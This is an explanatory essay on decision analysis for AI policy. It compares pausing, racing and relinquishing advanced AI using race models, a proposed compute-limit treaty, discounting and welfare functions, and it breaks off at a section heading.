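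An analyst can also estimate how many options are missing by having two teams make lists independently. Say one team lists 12 options, the other lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's options. If it also found half of all possible options, there are 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Teams with similar training tend to miss the same options, which makes the estimate too low, so it would help if one team came from outside AI policy.

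### One row for many kinds of pause

The worked example has a single row for "pause", but a pause can start early or late, cover one country or all of them, and be easy or hard to evade. If a pause is badly enforced, developers might evade it by moving to places with less oversight. This leaky pause scores 80 if safety is easy and 10 if it is hard, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52. The well-enforced pause still has an expected utility of 65, and developing now has 60, so whether a pause is better than developing now depends on which kind of pause it is.

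For features that the government controls, such as the starting date, the analyst can score the best version, because the government would choose it. The analyst shouldn't do the same for features that the government doesn't fully control, such as whether a pause leaks. If the probability of a leak is λ, the pause is worth 65 − 13λ, which beats the 60 points from developing now only when λ is below about 38 percent. Inspections that cut λ from 60 to 20 percent would raise the value of the pause from 57.2 to 62.4. The government should then pause with inspections if carrying them out would reduce that value by less than 2.4 points, and otherwise develop now.

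Bostrom describes 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, including leaks. Several others depend on timing. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. If people call for a pause that never happens and no catastrophe follows, they lose credibility.

Gaps in a pause's coverage cause different problems. Exempting national security pushes AI work into the military, which has less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while the training of new models stops, developers can make a sudden and more dangerous jump in capabilities when the pause ends, a problem known as overhang. The world will also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

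Countries may cheat on an agreement to pause, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. A government strong enough to prevent all cheating might also move towards totalitarianism. And a pause may never end. Whenever the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

The campaign alone could cause some of the harm. It might radicalise some supporters, lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers, or convince governments that AI is a strategic prize. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research as an acceptable alternative to pausing.

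*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) makes a similar point about new technologies in general. It says that the people who operate a technology may react to regulation "by circumvention or backlash", so regulators should plan to cope with those reactions as well as to prevent them.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for his 14 possibilities, so an analyst can't simply add them up and subtract the total from the score of every pause. They also apply to different pauses. He compares three:

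| Kind of pause | Advantages | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions | Needs no regulator; ends by itself when a competitor catches up | Very short, since leads are a few months at most |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Can last longer | Bureaucracy, a shift to military work, staying in place too long |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | With good verification, can avoid a shift to military work | Becoming permanent; a global enforcement system that turns oppressive |

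### What supporters of a halt reply

People who favour a halt have designed their version with many of these problems in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

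The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

The coalition would track AI chips to make evasion difficult. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later replace some of the inspections.

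If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then escalate to other means of disrupting the project. Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment would already limit what countries outside the treaty could do.

These terms address the worry about leaks fairly directly. Scher and colleagues agree that a partial pause would leak. They estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They also estimate that an American–Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

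To limit overhang, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a training run at the 10²⁴-operation limit would achieve what had once taken 81 times as many operations. Governments would enforce the research ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes, which is more feasible than it sounds because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A hardware overhang would remain, because the treaty lets people keep existing chips and make new ones. A country that broke the treaty might therefore be able to build superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI.

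They reply that oppression would be worse without a treaty, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Someone who expects advanced AI to spread widely would find this less persuasive.

They say less about how the halt would end. They list possible conditions, including years of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work, but leave the details open. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Bostrom worries most about endless postponement under this sort of arrangement, where an international body has broad discretion over timing.

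The two sides also want to stop at different times. Bostrom thinks a pause improves safety most when it comes late, after developers have a system capable of advanced AI but before they fully deploy it, because researchers can then test the system itself. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained such a system. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control the running of models as well as their training. A table with one row for "pause" hides this disagreement. A better table would have separate rows for an early halt and a late pause, and anyone who doubts that developers will recognise the right moment would score the late pause lower.

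### An option that nobody can choose

The government in the worked example can bind every developer worldwide, but no real government can. A state can restrict companies under its jurisdiction, propose a treaty and put pressure on other states. To check whether anyone could actually choose an option, an analyst can name the actor and write down what it would do on the first day. "The United States bans training runs above a certain size" is an option for a government, while "the world pauses" is a possible result of what many governments do.

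The simplest way to include the other actors is to treat their behaviour as uncertain. Suppose one company is deciding whether to stop and scores outcomes by how good they are for the world. If it stops and its rivals follow, the result is the pause, worth 65. If it stops and they carry on, the outcome is worth 58, slightly less than the 60 for developing now, because a careful company has left the race. If the rivals follow with probability r, stopping is worth 65r + 58(1 − r), which is more than 60 when r is above about 29 percent.

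The value of r should be the probability that the rivals stop if this company does, rather than a general forecast of whether they will stop, because the company's decision may affect theirs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) takes a cruder approach and treats the rival as a fixed deadline, limiting delay to 12 months.

However, rivals are making similar calculations about the company. An analyst can account for this with game theory by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. The analyst then no longer has to guess r but must specify what each player wants.

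### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind for AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

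If n teams choose without knowing anyone's skill, including their own, the probability of a safe outcome in equilibrium is

μ / (n × e), or 1 if that is smaller

At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster. If μ is also 1, two teams have a 50 percent chance of a safe outcome and five teams have 20 percent. If e falls to 0.4, two teams choose complete safety. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* highlights a more surprising result, that information increases the danger. When two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 can see each other's skill, the leader's safety is limited to the size of its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of a safe outcome falls from 50 to 33 percent. Treaty inspections that revealed who was ahead could therefore make a race more dangerous if they didn't also stop it.

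Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two countries that each choose once between a careful "baseline" strategy and an accelerated one. One country is certain to build advanced AI. The winner gets A and the other gets B. A careful country facing an accelerating rival has a probability x of winning, which is less than a half; otherwise their chances are equal. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the greater danger. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

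(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left-hand side is 24. The table gives the expected payoffs for one cost below 24 and one above it.

| What the countries do | c = 15 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 69 for that country, 21 for the other | 54 for that country, 6 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 45 each | 30 each |

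When c is 15, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both get 45 when they could have had 60 by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful also prefers to be careful, so mutual care is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, which lets countries show each other that they are being careful.

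Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model because one country's haste is enough to incur the full cost c, so being careful doesn't reduce that cost once the rival accelerates. If the second country's haste added more than 24 to the cost, care would be the better choice even against an accelerating rival. Abraham and colleagues' list of the model's limitations includes the assumptions that one country's haste incurs the full cost and that both countries see the same risks and rewards.

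A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), has more pessimistic results. In its basic game, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, though adding the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

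Companies face a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction of those resources into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving advanced AI has become negative. In a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. According to the same summary, if a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too.

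That would justify a high value of r, but another model is less encouraging. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, N labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all of them. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each surviving lab has without it. For three labs, the prize must be more than three times that value. In Gan's main case it is exactly three times, so a small slowdown has no effect on the rivals. They partly match a larger one.

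Gan also compares a race with a common rule, using a model of the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A rule that maximises their joint payoff lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6 percent. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the benefit is 33 times as large as the common rule would require, because the lab counts only a third of the reduction in danger and falls behind its rivals by waiting.

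Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose to race at that speed. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is or to predict whether labs will race. It does show how badly an analyst could go wrong by scoring one lab's pause as if it were a rule for all labs.

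Even an agreement among several companies may not set a common rule on speed. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat but not to slow the race, since each lab gains as much as before from speeding up.

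An agreement to slow down may also become harder to keep over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-making firms that can each choose any speed from a full stop to the maximum. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if their capabilities are only slightly beyond what is safe, but race if their capabilities are far beyond it. A joint pause could therefore be realistic now but not later.

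### What would happen and what could happen

If a government could carry out a pause properly but probably won't, should the analyst score the pause it could carry out or the one it would? Moral philosophers have argued about this kind of case since the 1970s. In a well-known example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it. The question is whether he should accept, given that he could write the review but won't if he accepts.

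Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say the professor should not accept, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists, such as Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman, say he should, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape an obligation by pointing to their own faults. Actualists reply that, under possibilism, the professor should do something that will leave everyone worse off.

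In the worked example, a pause is worth 65 if the government keeps to it. Suppose it is worth only 55 if the government gives in to pressure and ends it early, because that delays the benefits of AI without giving researchers enough time. A possibilist would start the pause, since the government is able to see it through. An actualist would start it only if the chance that the government would see it through was above 50 percent, and would otherwise develop now, which is worth 60.

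The actualist score seems the right one for advising a real government, because people will live with what actually happens. But the possibilist score is still useful. A government that expected to give in could look for a way to bind itself, such as a law that its successors would find hard to repeal, and the gap between 60 and 65 makes this worth up to 5 points. Douglas Portmore, a philosopher at Arizona State University, has defended an intermediate view, on which a plan counts as an option only if the intentions a person can form now would ensure that they carry it out. On that view, a pause that the government can't make itself keep is not yet an option, but passing the law may be.

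This dispute is about a decision maker's own future choices. Both sides normally take other people's choices as given, so a possibilist company wouldn't assume that its rivals will pause just because they could. The difficulty returns when the decision maker is a group. The world's governments could together pause, but none of them can make the others do so. A global pause is therefore an option if the analyst is advising "humanity", but not if the analyst is advising Japan.

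In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan proposed a way to connect the two. Each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. For AI, the group might be two governments rather than all of them. Bostrom describes a two-country pause. If American and Chinese projects were level as they approached dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

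## What are the options scored against?

The worked example gives relinquishment 50 points out of 100, a score that an analyst has to derive from the government's objectives. A government might want to avoid catastrophe, cure diseases and make people richer, but it can't maximize all three. To combine these objectives into one score, the analyst has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another, and whose well-being counts.

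### One scale or several

Economists usually put everything on a single scale, often money. They value lives by what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. On this scale, a safety rule that cost $1 billion would break even if it prevented 100 expected deaths.

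Some decision makers can't accept a fixed exchange rate between lives and dollars, or don't know what theirs is. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is about how such a person can keep the objectives separate and work out the trade-offs between them. In the simplest version, the analyst scores each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion and adds up the results:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

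where each v is a score and each w is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1.

The worked example implicitly scores the options on two criteria. One is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 60 percent for developing now, 76.5 percent for the pause and 100 percent for relinquishment. The other is how good the world will be if there is no catastrophe, which is 100, 85 and 50 for the same three options. The table rescales both criteria so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 100, then shows the weighted totals for three different weights on avoiding catastrophe.

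| Option | Avoiding catastrophe | Benefits | Total, weight 30% | Total, weight 50% | Total, weight 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 0 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Pause | 41 | 70 | 61 | 56 | 50 |
| Relinquish | 100 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

Moving the weight from 30 to 70 percent reverses the whole ranking, although nobody has changed their mind about any fact.

When choosing weights, people tend to make the mistake of giving safety a high weight because they think it is very important, even if the options hardly differ in safety. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, recommends swing weighting, in which the analyst asks how much it matters to go from the worst option to the best on each criterion. Here that means comparing a rise from 60 to 100 percent in the chance of avoiding catastrophe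 with a rise from 50 to 100 in benefits. If the options' chances of avoiding catastrophe ranged only from 98 to 99 percent, safety should get a much lower weight.

Another problem is that a weighted sum is valid only if the criteria are independent in certain ways (Eisenführ, Weber and Langer, 2010). These two aren't, because the benefits of AI are worth nothing to people who don't survive. The original table in effect multiplies the two, giving the pause 0.765 × 85 = 65. According to the Government Analysis Function, one sign of this problem is that people answer "it depends" when asked for a trade-off. When public money is at stake, British policy allows the method only for narrowing a long list, and requires officials to use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the short list.

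### Wealth and diminishing returns

To score an outcome for a whole society, an analyst needs a welfare function, a rule that combines many people's well-being into one number. The usual one in economics is a discounted sum of utilities:

W = Σ Nₜ × u(cₜ) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ, summed over every future year t

Nₜ is the number of people alive in year t, cₜ is how much each consumes, u is the utility they get from it, and ρ is the rate at which the analyst discounts later utility. After an extinction, Nₜ is zero.

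A common choice for u is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each time consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ, which is 2 when γ is 1 and 4 when γ is 2. When γ is exactly 1, economists use the natural logarithm of c, since the formula would divide by zero.

When γ is above 1, this formula gives negative numbers, so life would be worse than death if death scores 0. Jones therefore adds a constant, set so that a year of life in the United States today is worth six years of consumption. The table shows the resulting value of a year of life at higher levels of consumption.

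| γ | Today's consumption | Twice as much | Ten times as much | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.69 | 8.30 | No limit |
| 1.25 | 6 | 6.64 | 7.75 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.38 | 6.495 | 6.5 |

At γ = 2, unlimited wealth would add 1 point to a life already worth 6, while extinction would take away all 6. So if AI mainly offers wealth, a high γ favours delay or relinquishment, and a low γ favours haste. The acceptable risk of extinction in Jones's models falls steeply as γ rises from 1 to 2.

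This is a problem because the best value is uncertain over much of that range. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), independent advice to the British Treasury, gives 1 to 1.5 as the plausible range for the same parameter and recommends 1.25. At 1.25, unlimited wealth could add 4 points instead of 1. An analyst who set γ to 1.25 would gamble much more readily than one who used 2.

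The value of γ matters less if AI helps people live longer, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. Jones describes the extra years as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Who is deciding also matters, because poor people have more reason than rich people to accept a gamble on AI. At γ = 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the American average has a utility of 3, and unlimited wealth would more than double it.

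### Discounting

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets out how British officials discount the future costs and benefits of public projects. The annual rate is

r = δ + μg + L

The first term, δ, is 0.5 percent for preferring things sooner. The second is 2 percent, because officials expect people to get richer by 2 percent a year (g) and an extra pound is worth less to richer people. How much less depends on μ, which plays the role of γ and is set to 1 here. The third, L, is 1 percent for catastrophic risk, such as a natural disaster that disrupts the project, which brings the total to 3.5 percent.

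That rate applies to money. The welfare function above already accounts for diminishing returns through u, so its ρ should leave out the second term. Britain similarly discounts health at only 1.5 percent because officials assume a year of healthy life doesn't lose value as people get richer.

L fits AI policy badly because it is the same whatever the government does, whereas a pause is meant to change the chance of a catastrophe. And if the analyst has already scored an AI catastrophe as an outcome, including it in L would count it twice.

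Freeman and Groom would lower the discount rate to 3 percent for most projects over the first 30 years, and to 1.5 percent for projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparation. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe could plausibly qualify for the 1.5 percent rate. A benefit 30 years away counts for 36 percent of its value at the current rate and 64 percent at 1.5 percent. For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommend analyzing welfare explicitly instead of using a standard rate.

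Discounting future years can favour launching superintelligence either sooner or later. Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it and would have 1,400 with it, if death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds. Without discounting, a successful launch makes the rest of a person's life 35 times as valuable. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, it is only 1.8 times as valuable, because most of the extra years are far away. The risk of dying in a failed launch is near and barely discounted, so discounting favours waiting. But if superintelligence would also make life much better, waiting delays that improvement, and a high enough discount rate then favours launching sooner.

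In Jones's model, which counts future generations, less discounting favours caution, at least when AI offers only wealth. The result is the opposite in Bostrom's model because the distant future there is the reward for a successful launch, whereas in Jones's it is mostly what extinction would destroy.

### People alive now

On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or will exist whatever is chosen, count. In practice this means people alive today, because a decision as large as whether to build advanced AI would affect who meets whom and so which children are born. The analyst can add up their quality-adjusted life years (QALYs):

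W = Σ Sᵢₜ × qᵢₜ, summed over every living person i and every future year t

where Sᵢₜ is the probability that the person is still alive in year t, and qᵢₜ is their quality of life that year, with 1 for full health.

This view generally favours haste, because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and advanced AI would come too late for those who die during a delay. Extinction is less bad on this view than on others, because the only loss counted is the remaining years of people now alive. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, and all years treated as equally good, relinquishment would score about 3 in the worked example instead of 50.

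All of this depends on AI extending life. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers the case in which no one alive today survives to benefit from very advanced technology. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each living person, a harm he puts in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. If some people alive today might survive that long, both speed and safety matter a great deal, and a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of everyone dying in a catastrophe.

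People may also value their first extra decades more than later ones. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them. Bostrom allows for this by applying the utility formula to life years instead of consumption, with γ = 0.26, a typical value from health economics. The coin flip is then worth 84 percent of the life a person already has, so they would refuse it. A life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. This makes waiting more attractive, but people who die too early to get the longer life still lose a lot.

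### Everyone who could ever live

The impersonal view also counts people who may never be born. Its simplest welfare function is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, with no discounting:

W = Σ wᵢ, summed over everyone who ever lives

where wᵢ is the lifetime well-being of person i.

Bostrom's 2003 paper estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that each could support 10¹⁰ people. Every second's delay in settling these stars would then lose more than 10¹³ potential lives, which at first looks like an argument for haste.

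But galaxies last for billions of years. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of the total, the same expected loss as raising the risk of losing everything by one percentage point. So Bostrom concludes that reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Scored this way, a pause of a few years in the worked example would lose almost nothing if safety is easy. Its score in that case would rise from 85 to almost 100, and its overall lead over developing now would grow from 5 points to about 16.

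The same reasoning counts against permanent relinquishment. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes anything that drastically and permanently limits what humanity could become. If people can't settle other star systems without advanced AI, giving that technology up forever could be almost as bad as extinction, even if everyone on Earth lived comfortably.

Jones gives a simple example of how an impersonal total can favour taking a risk. Suppose the same number of people are born each year, and AI would double their lifespans. The population in every future year would then double, and so would the total score, which makes up for a chance of extinction of up to 50 percent. This assumes that the alternative is never having the longer lives. If people could have them a century later at less risk, waiting would usually be better.

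Another difficulty is that an AI that killed everyone might settle the stars itself. Whether the future would then be lost depends on whether the lives of AI systems count.

### Priority to the worse off

A prioritarian welfare function gives more weight to a benefit if it goes to someone badly off. One way is to apply a function with diminishing returns to each person's well-being before adding:

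W = Σ g(wᵢ), for example with g(w) = √w

Prioritarianism is different from diminishing returns to money. A hundred dollars may do a poor person more good than a rich one, but a prioritarian would prefer the poor person to have it even if it did both equal good. Official British guidance currently includes similar weights. Its inequality parameter of 1.3 makes a pound worth about 2.5 times as much to someone with half the typical income.

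Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours launching advanced AI sooner. People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of those who are old or ill won't live to see a safer one. Poor countries have younger populations, but people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

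Suppose an older person and a younger person face a choice between two launches:

- An early launch has a 25 percent chance of killing both of them at once. Otherwise, the older person lives 40 more years and the younger one 100. Their expected years are 30 and 75.
- A late launch is safe, but the older person dies after 10 years, before it happens. The younger one lives 100 more years.

The late launch gives more expected years in total, 110 to 105. If we add the square roots of each person's years instead, the early launch scores higher, 14.1 to 13.2, because the older person gains so much from it.

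However, this calculation applies the square root to each person's expected years. A prioritarian could instead apply it to the years each person actually lives, then average over the possible outcomes. The early launch then scores 0.75 × (√40 + √100) = 12.2, and the late launch scores higher, at 13.2. Many prioritarians prefer this second version because it counts how badly off people end up. It also lowers the score of any gamble with lives, which weakens the argument for haste.

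The argument also depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are people with the fewest years left, older people get priority, which favours haste. If they are people who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get priority, and most of them have time to wait. Bostrom rejects the second standard using the case of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug, of which there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which still favours haste in rich countries because people now around 80 can expect the shortest lives overall. He is unsure whether it does in poor countries, where many infants die.

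A fourth standard, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, favours delay. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. A successful launch is then worth less, because centuries of extra life hardly count. Young people have the most to lose from a failed launch, and also get priority, because they may not reach 70.

Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If AI restored people's health, he sees no reason for their years to stop being valuable at 70. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence about whether a person's 300th year would be worth as much as their 30th.

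### When one term swamps the rest

The value of preventing human extinction can be so large that nothing else affects the result. Barrett and Baum found published estimates ranging from $600 trillion, by the judge Richard Posner in 2004, to infinity, by the economist Martin Weitzman in 2009. Posner's figure is low on the money scale above, at about $94,000 for each person alive in 2004, less than a hundredth of the $10 million that Jones uses for an American life.

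Weitzman was writing about climate change, and the infinite expected loss in his analysis comes from the utility formula. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper bound but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite if the probabilities of worse and worse collapses don't shrink fast enough.

Posner values the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, so lowering the risk by one in a million is worth $600 million. If extinction is infinitely bad, lowering the risk by any amount is worth more than all other goods together. But a reduction of one in a million is then worth as much as a reduction of one in ten, so the analyst can't rank the options that reduce the risk. The benefits of AI can cause the same problem, because solving society's problems could be worth at least as much as preventing extinction, as Barrett and Baum point out.

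Very large finite values can also produce strange advice. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, describes a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. This seems a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for an unimaginably long life and less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting it.

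One way to stop the trades is to put a ceiling on utility. If the ceiling is 100 and a person already has 99.9, they will refuse any additional risk of death above 0.1 percent, whatever they could gain. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories timid. The objection to them is that they can require people to pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Somebody also has to choose the ceiling, and that choice may determine which option scores highest. The worked example already has a ceiling of 100.

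Another response is to ignore very small probabilities, such as any below one in a million. This is a problem when many small risks add up. If 1,000 developers each raise the probability of extinction by one in two million, each can ignore the harm it does, but together they raise the probability by one in 2,000. Ignoring small probabilities also makes little difference to a government that thinks the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. It matters more to a single donor, whose contribution to safety research may change that chance very slightly.

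A third response is to accept the result, including the devil's bargain. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless. The objection is that someone who follows such a theory will almost certainly end up with nothing, and that anyone can control their choices by describing a large enough prize. A government that reasoned this way might have to neglect a likely catastrophe to address a far less likely event with even higher stakes.

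Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory that avoids both timidity and recklessness has to give up transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Without that rule, the dying person could approve every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but they might then keep swapping tickets in a cycle. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post about their paper, goes further and argues that the theory breaks when values are huge and that people can reasonably set it aside. They would then need some other way to choose when careful comparison seems especially valuable. Cost-effectiveness analysis avoids putting a value on extinction, but does so by fixing the goal in advance.

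### The welfare of AI systems

All the welfare functions so far add up the well-being of people. Barrett and Baum ask whether an advanced AI's own welfare should be an objective too. Many welfare functions rest on the idea that it is good to satisfy the preferences of sentient beings or to improve their experiences, which isn't restricted to humans. If an AI is sentient, its welfare arguably counts. Whether an AI can be sentient is a very hard question in the philosophy of mind, so an analyst may have to assign a probability to AI sentience.

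On a person-affecting view, advanced AI systems that don't exist yet have no claim to be created, although developers would have to consider their welfare once they existed. On the impersonal view, their welfare could outweigh everyone else's. Bostrom's 2003 paper estimates that each second of delay loses 10¹³ potential lives, or 10²⁹ if computers powered by the stars could simulate human minds. His 2026 paper leaves out digital minds with moral status, calling them relevant but too hard to include in a first analysis.

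Counting AI welfare would also change the score for a catastrophe. The worked example sets it at 0, which assumes that whatever the AI does afterwards has no value. If the AI systems that replaced people had good lives, the score might be 20. Developing now would then be worth 68 and the pause 69.7. If the catastrophe scored above about 30, developing now would be the better choice. If those systems suffered, the score could be negative. At minus 20, the pause's lead would grow from 5 points to about 8.

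## Is giving up advanced AI better than developing it?

People called for giving up advanced AI long before today's systems existed. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine about the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including superintelligent machines that might compete with people for resources. According to a news report by Markoff (2000), Joy worried that small groups could use these technologies because they would need only knowledge, and that the products might copy themselves. He feared that a single accident or attack could then do enormous damage. He saw only one realistic alternative, "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

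Joy himself doubted that anyone could hold companies back. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were better than relinquishment. If he was right, relinquishment doesn't belong on anyone's short list, though humanity might still choose it if it could.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for giving up advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Bostrom describes their position, they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. They want nations to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, but they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with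 help from people genetically engineered to be exceptionally intelligent.

Barnett and Scher, of the same institute, give similar reasons for the halt they proposed in May 2025. They think developers are on course to build AI that far surpasses people, with little understanding of how it works and no robust way to control it. They expect that, by default, people will lose control of it and probably go extinct. The halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could resume without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. A halt that long is in practice relinquishment, because nobody can foresee its end.

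In the worked example, someone who thinks there is a 95 percent chance that safety is hard gets an expected value of 5 for developing now, 37.5 for the pause and 50 for relinquishment. An opponent of relinquishment can dispute either the 95 percent or the value of 50 assigned to relinquishment. Economists and philosophers who have modelled the choice mostly study that value, asking how good life without advanced AI is compared with life after it succeeds.

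### The break-even risk

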